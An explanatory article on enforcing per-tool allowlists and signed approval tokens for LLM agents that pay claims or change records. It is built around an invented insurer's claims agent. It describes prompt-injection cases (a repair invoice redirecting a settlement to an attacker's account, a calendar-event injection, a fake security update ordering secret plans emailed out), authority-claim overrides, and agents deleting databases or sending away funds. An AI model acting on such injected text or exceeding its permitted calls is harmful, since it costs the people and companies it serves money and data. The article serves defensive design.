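# Per-tool allowlists and co-signed approval tokens for LLM agents that move money or change records

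## What is a state-mutating tool, and what can go wrong when an agent calls one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can describe a refund but cannot issue one. An LLM agent is a model joined to software that gives it tools, which are functions that do things like look up a customer, send a message, pay a bill or delete a record. Tools that pay or delete are called state-mutating tools because calling one changes something outside the conversation, such as a balance, a claim's status or a stored record.

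Per-tool allowlists and co-signed approval tokens are two controls on state-mutating tools. An allowlist is a machine-readable list of the tools an agent may call and the argument values it may use with each. Software blocks any call the list doesn't permit. An approval token is a signed, expiring record that permits one exact call. "Co-signed" has no settled meaning, but here it means that the company's policy software and at least one person have both signed for the same call. Both controls run in ordinary code outside the model, so the model's mistakes cannot switch them off.

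### An insurer's agent

Consider an invented insurer whose agent helps claims handlers. It has four tools, two of which move money.

| Tool | What a call does | Human signatures |
|---|---|---|
| `read_claim` | Returns the claim file | None |
| `draft_letter` | Saves an unsent letter | None |
| `settle_claim(claim_id, amount, payee_account)` | Pays a claim and marks it settled | None up to €500, within a daily unsigned total of €2,000; one above €500; two above €10,000 |
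| `debit_account(account, amount, reference)` | Takes money from an account | One above €100 |

Four unsigned settlements of €500 therefore use up a day's allowance. The settlement for claim C-1042 is larger, at €4,800, and one person has to sign for it. It is payable to the account the insurer has on file for the policyholder.

### From request to payment

Suppose a handler asks the agent to settle C-1042. The work then goes round a loop.

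1. The host, which is the software around the model, sends the model the handler's request together with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The host reads the call and runs the matching code. For `settle_claim`, that code instructs the payment system.
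4. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which proposes another call or writes its final answer.

On the second pass, after `read_claim` has returned the file, the model's output might be this:

```json
{
  "name": "settle_claim",
  "arguments": {
    "claim_id": "C-1042",
    "amount": 4800,
    "payee_account": "policyholder-account-on-file"
  }
}
```

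No money has moved at this point. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI likewise describes the call as data that the model passes to an application, whose code can then look something up or take the suggested action. Between the second step and the third, a payment therefore always exists only as text held by conventional software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses this moment as its unit of analysis because the requester's identity, the permission and the policy must all be brought together there.

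The loop also returns errors to the model. If the payment system rejects a malformed date, the host normally passes the error back, and the model can correct the date and try again. This is useful for fixing formatting mistakes, but the model may also respond to a refusal by making a different call.

### The Model Context Protocol

Hosts usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) describes it as a practical way to link AI applications to tools, data and services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client inside the host uses them. The client sends a `tools/list` request to learn what the server offers and a `tools/call` request to run one tool. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a unique name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which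 formally defines the arguments the tool takes. A schema that requires only a number accepts both 4,800 and 4,800,000.

MCP is widely used, though these figures count downloads and tools, not payments. The July Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only look things up.

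The MCP specification treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and invoke them by itself. It requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A person "should" always be able to deny a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation that implementers can decline. An insurer that adopts MCP therefore gets a uniform format for `settle_claim` but still has to build the €500 limit itself.

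### Reading, changing and undoing

The distinction between reading data and changing it is much older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, illustrates the word "permission" by contrasting permission to read with permission to write. By that distinction, `read_claim` reads, while `settle_claim` and `debit_account` write.

MCP has labels for this purpose, called annotations. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive (it removes or overwrites data rather than only adding to it), idempotent (repeating an identical call does no further harm) or open-world (it deals with outside parties). By default, a tool without labels is treated as able to write, possibly destructive, unsafe to repeat and open-world. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says in a post on annotations that these labels are hints. A server's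 operator can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, and many servers provide no labels. The insurer therefore has to classify its tools by what their code does.

"Destructive" is also a poor guide to what can be undone. A payment adds a line to a ledger and deletes nothing, but getting the money back usually depends on the receiving bank or the recipient's goodwill. A deleted record may be only a minor nuisance if there was a backup an hour earlier. The important questions for control are whether the insurer can restore the earlier state itself, how soon, and what has happened to other people in the meantime.

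Some tools are hard to classify. `draft_letter` mutates state because it saves a document in the claim file, but a handler can delete the draft before anyone outside reads it. The classification would change if the insurer's mail system posted every saved draft overnight. A hold on a customer's funds blocks money without moving it, and the insurer or bank can release it, but releasing it does not reverse the effects of a rent payment that bounced during the hold.

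The hardest case is a read that also sends data out. Suppose the agent also had a tool for fetching web pages, and the model requested an address containing the policyholder's name and medical details. No record at the insurer would change, but the details would reach an outside server and nobody could get them back. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues say that low-risk reads need authorisation, as writes do. It seems right to treat any tool that sends private data to an outside party as state-mutating in effect, whatever its label.

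### Three causes of a wrong call

A tool call can be well formed and still be wrong. In the simplest case, there is no attacker, and the model misreads a fact or fills in a bad value.

The best-documented payment loss of this kind is that of Lobstar Wilde, an autonomous trading agent that gave away its holdings of a cryptocurrency token in February 2026. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), puts the loss at $441,000 and attributes it to a misinterpreted request for a small donation. The agent's maker, pashpashpash, disagrees in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, writing that the agent understood the request well enough but had lost its memory of its own balance.

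By his account, strangers had created a token in the agent's name and given it five per cent of the supply. The agent had formed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth and sending it to people who begged online. Then a tool name longer than 200 characters made the conversation impossible to load, and the maker had to start a new session. The agent read its old logs and resumed the habit, but did not recover the information that it already held millions of tokens. When someone asked for 4 solana, about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 of the token and then checked its balance. It found 52 million tokens, mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

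The maker's account of the mechanism deserves more weight than the database summary, which is AI-generated, but it is still one person's reconstruction of his own agent's failure. He had suspected prompt injection and ruled it out. The dollar figures are uncertain because nobody could expect to sell a twentieth of a coin's supply at the quoted price. Even so, it is clear that the agent used the intended tool and recipient but got the amount wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. The blockchain transfer was irreversible, but a limit of even $1,000 per transfer, enforced in code, would have stopped it.

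Agents can also damage records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) lists a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database, and an agent that mistakenly deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta.

A second cause, prompt injection, does involve an attacker, who plants text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as instructions. This works because the handler's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a claimant's email all reach the model as text, and models cannot reliably tell which text they should obey. The MCP post on annotations describes a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a Google Calendar event. An agent read the event with a calendar tool, and the attacker could then act through a second tool that could run code on the user's machine. In the insurer's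 case, the instructions might be in a repair invoice attached to C-1042, where a line in small type states that the policyholder has changed banks and that settlements must go to a new account. The resulting call would have the right claim and amount, but the attacker's account as payee.

The same post cites developer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when an agent can reach private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Users create this combination without noticing by adding tools from several servers to one session. `read_claim` meets the first two conditions by itself, since claim files contain whatever claimants choose to send.

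The remaining cause is an over-broad request. A user asks an agent to clean up old files, and the agent calls `delete_file` without knowing which files the user considers old. A claims handler who types "settle the outstanding storm claims" may have forgotten that several are in dispute. Nobody has attacked the system, and the model has arguably done as it was told. Such cases are hard to distinguish from model error, because a more careful agent would have asked before acting.

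The differences between these causes matter relatively little when designing controls, because each cause ends in a tool call. Software can inspect the call's tool name and arguments without knowing why the model produced them.

### Old principles for a new caller

Two of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial apply to that inspection. Least privilege means every program and user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An agent that only writes letters should have no access to `debit_account`. The agent that settles C-1042 does need `settle_claim`, so the principle must also limit the arguments it can pass, including which claims, what sums and whose accounts. An allowlist is one way to write down those limits.

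Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. A host that checks only at the start of a session whether the agent may settle claims, and then allows all later settlements, does not provide it. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. For the insurer it changes constantly, and the fifth €500 settlement of the day has to get a different answer from the first.

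*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can happen when a program with real authority takes directions from someone else. A compiler at a timesharing company had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data were lost.

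Each check had worked, but Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and its user's, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. His colleagues first added a way to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that identifies one object and authorises its use, so a user could only hand the compiler access he already had.

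The insurer's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It works for the handler and uses the insurer's payment credentials, but it may take the payee from a document that a stranger wrote. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. The agent's case is probably worse than the compiler's, because a programmer could find the line of code where the compiler took a file name from its user, whereas a model blends all its inputs and cannot reliably report which one determined the payee.

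### Digests, authentication codes and signatures

An approval that is valid for only one exact call needs a way to show that the call has not changed and that the right person approved it. Three standard cryptographic tools provide this.

A digest is a short fingerprint of data, computed by a hash function that always gives the same digest for the same input. Changing the amount in the C-1042 call from 4800 to 4801 produces a completely different digest, and with a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second call that matches the first one's digest. But computing a digest requires no secret, so an intruder who alters the call can also compute a new digest for it.

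A shared-key authentication code closes that gap. The sender computes a short code from the data and a secret key, and the receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the code and compares the two. A match shows that someone with the key produced the code for exactly these data. But anyone who can check a code can also make one. If the payment service shares a key with the approver's software, an auditor cannot tell from the code which of the two created it.

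A public-key signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone may have the public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. The payment service can therefore verify a manager's signature on C-1042 without being able to forge it. A valid signature shows only that someone used the manager's private key, so anyone who steals that key can sign as the manager.

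Hua and colleagues have working software that combines digests and signatures for logs of agents' actions. After each action, the software computes a digest of all the records so far, signs it with a key made for that session and sends the result to the user. The matching public key is registered before the session begins. If the company running the agent later edits a record, the log's digest will no longer match the one the user holds.

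## Why is an instruction in the prompt not a permission?

The easiest way to give the insurer's agent a spending limit is to state it in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that the host already sends the model before the handler's request. A developer can add a line that forbids settlements above €500 without a signature. This needs no new software and works much of the time. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes rules in the system prompt as a prevailing way to give agents a company's policies.

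The added line is not a permission, however, because it only changes how likely the model is to produce each output. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and builds its output from the likely ones. With the line in the prompt, a `settle_claim` call for €4,800 becomes much less likely, but the model can still produce it. Developers can make the output largely repeatable by setting the model to always take the most likely continuation. Even then, nobody can tell from the prompt alone what that continuation will be for a claim file the model has never processed.

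A permission has to determine whether each call may run. That decision should depend only on facts the insurer has chosen to consider, such as the amount, the payee and the signatures, and it should stay the same however urgently somebody asks.

The model also reads the rule in the same context as text from outsiders, such as the repair invoice attached to C-1042. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the contents of documents, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. This training makes the model more likely to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the invoice states that the €500 limit does not apply to storm claims, the model has two conflicting statements about the limit and may follow the wrong one.

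An instruction in the prompt therefore influences which calls the model makes, but it doesn't check them. Someone could accept this and still think it unimportant if forbidden calls were rare enough, and the disagreement is mostly about how rare they are.

### An allowlist written into the prompt

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, the independent researcher Uppala (2026) tested the most explicit form of instruction, a list naming the permitted tools. Uppala assembled 507 tools in MCP format, modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and labelled each with a domain such as payments, analytics or identity. Each of 200 handwritten tasks gave an agent from one domain a request that pointed towards a tool from another.

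There were four kinds of task, with 50 of each. One kind named the forbidden operation outright, another only implied it, a third claimed authority to override the controls, and a fourth put a harmless step before the forbidden one. The models saw between 71 and 182 tools per task, under three conditions. In the first, they had no guidance. In the second, the system prompt listed every authorised tool and prohibited all others "regardless of how the task is framed". In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tool servers) removed the unauthorised tools from the list before the model received it.

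| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt (95% interval) | Tools filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% (1.8–7.7) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% (7.4–16.9) | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% (30.5–43.9) | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model selected an unauthorised tool. With the allowlist in the prompt, Llama did so in 8 of 200 tasks, Haiku in 23 and Qwen in 74. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, succeeding in 96% of cases without guidance and 22% with the allowlist. In one such task, a self-declared chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and Haiku selected Stripe's refund tool. Qwen did worst on implied requests, at 58% with the allowlist. Uppala blames training that rewards finishing the task and deferring to authority, which is plausible, but the experiment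 has no comparison that could confirm it.

These rates probably overstate how often a real agent would go wrong, because the setup forced the model to call a tool. An analytics agent that receives a refund request should often call no tool, but the models did not have that choice. In another test, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that their authorised tools could not satisfy and let them answer without a call. With only the prompt to restrain them, Haiku made no call in 99 cases, Qwen in 35 and Llama in 13. The forced choice may therefore explain much of Haiku's 11.5% rate. But Haiku completed only 19.3% of 140 legitimate requests under the same prompt, so some of its apparent restraint was a general reluctance to call tools.

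The evidence has other limits. It comes from one author using one prompt template. The Llama and Qwen models tested are small, and Haiku is the light version of a generation that Anthropic has since replaced. The experiment also measured which tool a model selected but did not run any refunds.

The zeros in the last column follow from the setup rather than the model's behavior, since a model that must choose from a list without forbidden tools cannot choose a forbidden one. This makes the result useful, because it would hold for any model and any wording of the request. The proxy also needs to check each call when it arrives, as Uppala's does, because a model can write the name of a tool that was never on its list.

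Filtering would not help with C-1042, however, because the claims agent needs `settle_claim` and the rule concerns the amount.

### The same rules, instructed and enforced

Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches on rules of that kind. Their system, PCAS, takes an existing agent and rules written in a language derived from Datalog, a logic language whose queries always finish. It records each message, tool call and result in a graph and links each one to the earlier events it depended on. When the agent proposes an action, a reference monitor holds it and checks the rules against the graph, then either releases the action or blocks it and returns the reason. Because the graph preserves history, a rule can forbid an external email if the agent has read both an untrusted file and a secret one.

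For their main comparison they used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under long written policies. They picked six airline and retail tasks that tend to provoke violations and ran each five times on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, giving 90 runs per condition. One condition put the written policy, about 2,000 words, in the prompt, while the other left it out and relied on the monitor and its feedback. The agents passed 43 runs (48%) with the policy in the prompt and 84 (93%) with the monitor.

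Some failures occurred under very little pressure. In one task, a customer wants to cancel an accidental booking, which the policy does not cover, and then calls it a change of plans. The three models passed 1 of 15 runs with instructions alone and all 15 with enforcement. In four of five runs of another task, Claude added checked bags that the customer had declined.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026), which presents a rival checker called the Open Agent Passport, repeats the PCAS paper's description of the rise from 48% to 93% as an improvement in policy compliance. The figures are actually the share of runs that passed, and a run can fail without breaking a rule. All six failures under enforcement were reasoning errors, such as paying with the wrong card. GPT-5.2 also failed three of its five return-and-exchange runs in both conditions, without the monitor blocking anything. The six tasks were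 also chosen to cause trouble.

A revised version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, reports a fairer test. Each model attempts all 164 airline and retail tasks four times, with the written policy in the prompt both with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. These smaller gains are a better guide to ordinary customer service.

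Palumbo and colleagues also tested an attack in which a file contained a fake system update, supposedly approved by the company's head of security, with instructions to email secret merger plans to an outside address. GPT-4.1-mini had an instruction in its prompt not to leak data, but it sent the plans in all five trials. With enforcement, no plans leaked under any of the three policy configurations. In one of them, the injection still fooled the agent, which tried eight times to send the email, but the monitor blocked every attempt.

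Five trials on one small model show that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence of how often prompts fail. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests another checker that runs before each call, provides a larger count on τ²-bench, and it counts executed calls, whereas Uppala counted selected ones. It replayed the unguarded runs and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had executed and changed state. With the guard on, 1,702 calls were stopped, and none of them ran. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference small enough to be chance, although one model lost 6.5 percentage points and another gained 4.4.

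Enforcement works only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the facts it relies on are true. The cancellation rule, for example, depends on code that extracts the customer's reason from the conversation. If that code misreads the reason, the monitor applies the rule to a false fact. Broad rules can also prevent the agent from completing ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, a FORGE policy based on where information came from cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A fixed limit on an amount should interfere with far fewer tasks, because it doesn't affect calls under the limit.

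### Do newer models obey well enough?

Models have become better at following rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-bench runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. If that improvement continued for a few more generations, a separate check might look like something needed only when models were unreliable.

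Resistance to prompt injection has improved too. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that some attempts succeeded against every model. But the competition paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), reports that better models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 executed the harmful action only 1% to 3% of the time. When testers replay attacks from the competition on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, fewer than 1% succeed. *INFUSE* (2026) reports a much higher average across many models, with 19.6% of attacked runs judged compromised. However, its models had no added defences and included several old or small ones, so the figure is a poor guide to how the best models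 perform.

The sub-1% figure comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that also shows why the figure is misleading. Old attacks test only whether a model resists what people have already tried. The Google team had 16 cooperating agents write new injections for each target, with up to 320 attempts and a score after each. The aim was to make the target call an irrelevant tool with the right arguments, such as logging a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor.

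Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the attacker in 66 of 100 scenarios, or in 87 if the attacker stopped after 150 attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in one scenario.

Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts when weaker Gemini models wrote the injections, but only 87 when Argon wrote them itself. Better models therefore also write better attacks, and a rate measured this year may not hold against next year's attacks.

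In some respects this test was harsher than real life. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model and gave the attacker a score after each attempt, which someone who emails an invoice to an insurer would not get. They also used harmless goals, so a model could not resist the attack merely by recognising something dangerous. That last condition seems realistic for the insurer. The injected invoice in C-1042 asks for a routine settlement with a different account number, and nothing about the resulting call looks malicious. In a smaller test on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's outside defences switched on, the attacker still broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts each.

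The developers do not claim that training will solve this problem. After hardening Gemini against injections, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that "no model is completely immune", and Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying on model hardening alone. An insurer should still prefer the model that follows instructions better, since fewer bad calls will reach the check. But the insurer has no measurement that would justify removing the check.

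### One failure in a thousand

Suppose a future model broke the rules in only 0.1% of its calls, a fortieth of the rate in the best prompted result in Uppala's table. An agent that makes 10,000 calls a day would still make 10 forbidden calls a day on average. If failures were independent, the chance of a day without one would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%, which is roughly one day every 60 years.

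Most of an insurer's calls would only read claim files. If 500 of the 10,000 daily calls were settlements, and 0.1% of those broke the rule, a forbidden settlement would go out every other day on average. If each were the size of C-1042, the insurer would pay out about €876,000 a year without the required signature. Some of those payments would be for valid claims, but nobody would have checked them.

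An agent that makes 10,000 calls a day has an even chance of a year without a failure only if its failure rate is at most about one in 5.3 million. Testing cannot realistically establish a rate that low. When a test of *n* trials produces no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one in 5.3 million takes about 16 million. By the same formula, Llama's perfect score on the 50 two-step tasks is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The testing would also have to be repeated for each new model version, or even a reworded prompt.

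Attackers make the average rate even less informative, because their attempts are not a random sample of calls. An attacker can try different wordings until one works, then reuse it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds 99.8% of the time against an unprotected model and 99.5% against one with a protective instruction in its prompt. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so these percentages don't apply to better models, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success against any model whose failure rate per attempt is above zero.

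Code can be wrong too. A developer who types 5000 where the limit should be 500 lets through every unsigned settlement between those amounts, perhaps for months, whereas a model given the correct limit might have stopped most of them. Palumbo and colleagues state explicitly that a policy which permits an unsafe action will let it happen. The advantage of code is that people can find and fix such mistakes. A reviewer can read the number, and a test can submit settlements of €500.00 and €500.01. Unless someone changes the rule, the same calls will get the same results, whatever the claim file contains.

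### What the prompt is still good for

Including the limits in the prompt means the agent makes fewer calls that the software will refuse. If the system prompt includes the €500 limit, the agent can request a signature on C-1042 straight away. Otherwise it may propose the settlement, get an error and try something else, such as splitting the claim into ten smaller payments. Hong and colleagues suggest keeping some enforced rules in the prompt for this reason.

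The evidence for the benefit is modest. With the allowlist in the prompt, all three of Uppala's models completed more legitimate tasks than they did without guidance, a gain of 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points. Explaining a refusal also seems to help. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, agents that received an explanation completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 68.9% for those that received only a denial.

Uppala estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, to every request. Models also follow each instruction less reliably when they are given many. The insurer would do better to mention in the prompt only the few limits its agent meets every day and let the software enforce the rest.

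Requirements that no rule can express also belong in the prompt. Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 requirements for airline and other customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly all with simple checks. The share was lowest for the medical assistant, at 34 of 57, and its requirements were machine-written, so the overall figure is only a rough guide to what a real company would find.

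The other 33 requirements concerned tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) similarly notes that code can compare a value with a limit, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information. For the insurer, such judgements include whether a letter to a bereaved policyholder is tactful, or whether a claimant's angry email amounts to withdrawing the claim. A model with good instructions may handle these well, and a second model can review its work, though the second model can also be wrong.

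A company can replace some judgements with rules if it accepts a cruder version. Under one airline requirement in the study, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, so the model has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues propose an enforceable substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can apply that rule without error, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

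## What does a per-tool allowlist contain, and how is it evaluated?

An allowlist records the insurer's limits in a form that code can enforce, with one entry per tool. A program called the policy check compares each proposed call with the entry for its tool and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a human".

### The parts of an entry

The insurer's list could look like this. The format is invented, but the argument constraints use keywords from JSON Schema, a standard for describing structured data.

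```json
{
  "agent": "claims-agent",
  "default": "deny",
  "tools": {
    "read_claim": {
      "version": "1", "callers": ["claims-handler"],
      "args": { "claim_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{4}$" } },
      "rules": [ { "outcome": "allow" } ]
    },
    "draft_letter": {
      "version": "1", "callers": ["claims-handler"],
      "args": { "claim_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{4}$" },
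                "text": { "type": "string" } },
      "rules": [ { "outcome": "allow" } ]
    },
    "settle_claim": {
      "version": "2", "callers": ["claims-handler"],
      "args": { "claim_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{4}$" },
                "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
                "payee_account": { "type": "string" } },
      "rules": [
        { "if": "claim_status == 'disputed'", "outcome": "deny" },
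        { "if": "amount <= 500 and unsigned_today + amount <= 2000", "outcome": "allow" },
        { "if": "amount <= 10000", "outcome": "ask", "signatures": 1 },
        { "if": "amount > 10000", "outcome": "ask", "signatures": 2 }
      ]
    },
    "debit_account": {
      "version": "1", "callers": ["claims-handler"],
      "args": { "account": { "type": "string" },
                "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
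                "reference": { "type": "string" } },
      "rules": [
        { "if": "amount <= 100", "outcome": "allow" },
        { "if": "amount > 100", "outcome": "ask", "signatures": 1 }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry gives the tool's name and version, because a server's operator can change what a tool does without renaming it. For example, if an update switched `settle_claim` from cents to euros, a limit of 50,000 would permit €50,000 instead of €500. If a server doesn't number its versions, the insurer can store a digest of the tool's description and schema, and refuse calls when the digest changes. This would still miss a code change that left the description and schema the same.

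The `callers` line lists the roles of the people the agent may work for. The host has to take the caller's role from the login session, because a role supplied by the model is only as trustworthy as the text the model has read.

The `args` line gives each argument a type and a form, and the check refuses any argument not listed there. Without the minimum on the amount, a settlement of −€4,800 would pass the rule for small payments because it is below €500.

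The `rules` link limits to outcomes. They can use facts that are not in the call, here the claim's status and the day's unsigned total, which the check gets from the insurer's own systems. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents that uses similar rules. Each rule tests the tool's name, the arguments and the current state, then gives an outcome. The outcome "ask" holds the call until the required signatures arrive.

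### Three calls, line by line

Suppose handlers have already settled €900 of claims without a signature today. The agent now proposes a €300 settlement on another claim, the €4,800 settlement of C-1042, and a call to `update_bank_details`, which is not on the allowlist. The check applies the rules in the entry in order and stops at the first one that decides whether the call is allowed.

| Line of the list | €300 settlement | C-1042, €4,800 | `update_bank_details` |
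|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for this tool and version | Found | Found | None, so **deny** |
| Caller is a claims handler | Yes | Yes | |
| Arguments fit their types and forms | Yes | Yes | |
| Claim in dispute: deny | No match | No match | |
| Up to €500 and within the daily total: allow | 300 ≤ 500 and 900 + 300 ≤ 2,000, so **allow** | 4,800 > 500, no match | |
| Up to €10,000: one signature | | Match, so **ask**, one signature | |

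If handlers had already settled €1,800 without a signature, the €300 payment would have brought the total to €2,100. The fifth line would not have matched, and the sixth would have required a signature.

An agent could easily be offered a tool that isn't on its allowlist. For example, the customer records team adds `update_bank_details` to a server that the claims agent also uses, and the host finds it with its next `tools/list` request. The false bank details in C-1042's repair invoice then lead the model to call the new tool. The check refuses the call because the tool isn't listed, even though nobody in the claims department has considered whether the agent should have it.

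### Refusal by default, and which rule wins

That refusal comes from the `default` line. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for such a default in 1975. A mistake in a list of permissions usually makes the system refuse something it should have allowed, and people notice quickly. If the mistake is in a list of prohibitions, the system usually allows something it should have refused, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

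Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, denies a request unless a `permit` rule authorises it, and a matching `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` (*Cedar*, 2024). The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. A manager who adds a broad permission next year therefore can't accidentally cancel this year's prohibition. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses this override for an emergency stop, in which a single unconditional `forbid` rule turns off every tool behind a gateway.

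But a policy author can undo the default with one line. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes Cedar rules for a clinical agent that begin by permitting every action and then forbid particular ones. Under such rules, a newly added tool would run until somebody wrote a rule against it. Agentao has a similar gap. It rejects unknown tools, but if no rule covers a known tool, calls to that tool run unless its developer marked it as needing confirmation.

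Where rule order matters, prohibitions should come first. Agentao applies the first matching host rule, so a broad permission placed above a prohibition would override it. It therefore checks the current run's prohibitions before any of the host's rules. The insurer's rule against settling disputed claims comes first in its entry for the same reason.

Errors can also defeat a prohibition. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the language ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. This is safe for a `permit` rule, because the call then has one permission fewer, but ignoring a `forbid` rule removes a protection. If a request arrived without the claim's status, a rule forbidding settlement of disputed claims could fail with an error, and the outcome would then depend on the permission alone. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes Cedar's validator, which compares rules with a schema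 of the application's data and so catches a misspelt attribute before anyone uses the rule. The insurer could also permit settlement only when the status is "open", so that a missing status would lead to a refusal.

### Hiding a tool and refusing its call

A host can hide a tool by leaving it out of the list it sends to the model, as Uppala's proxy did, or it can show the tool and refuse particular calls. In Agentao, Jin and colleagues separate registration, which controls which tools the model can see, from authorisation, which controls whether a particular call may run. They treat only authorisation as the security boundary.

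Hiding a tool makes wrong calls rarer, because a model that has never received a description of `debit_account` will seldom try to use it. The shorter tool list also leaves more room in the context window for the task. Hiding a tool also keeps the model from reading any instructions in its description, where an attacker who controls the tool server can put them.

Hiding tools doesn't replace refusing calls, though, because a model can still try to call a hidden tool, and `settle_claim` can't be hidden because the claims agent needs it. The insurer should hide the tools the agent never needs and check every call, including calls to hidden tools.

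### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* specifies the Open Agent Passport, which splits the allowlist into two documents, a passport and a policy pack. The passport lists one agent's capabilities, such as charging a payment, and its limits, such as $5,000 per transaction. A registry signs the passport so that any later edit can be detected. A policy pack holds the rules for one kind of action. For example, the refund pack requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and denies the refund if any of them falls outside the passport's limits.

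For each proposed call, the algorithm runs through these steps and stops at the first denial.

1. Deny if the passport is not active.
2. Deny if the passport doesn't list the capability.
3. Find the policy pack for that capability, and deny if there is none.
4. Deny if the agent's assurance level is below the pack's minimum. This level records how far someone has verified who is behind the agent, from a bare declaration up to bank statements.
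5. Test each rule in the pack, and deny if its condition is true.
6. If the passport requires approval, return "escalate", which means ask a human.
7. Otherwise allow.

The software signs a record of every decision. In a benchmark of 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting the network trip to the service.

The second and third steps refuse calls by default, but the fifth step's rules only describe calls to refuse. Once a capability is in the passport, any call that matches none of those rules goes through. If the insurer listed settlements in the passport but forgot the rule on amounts, it would authorise settlements of any size.

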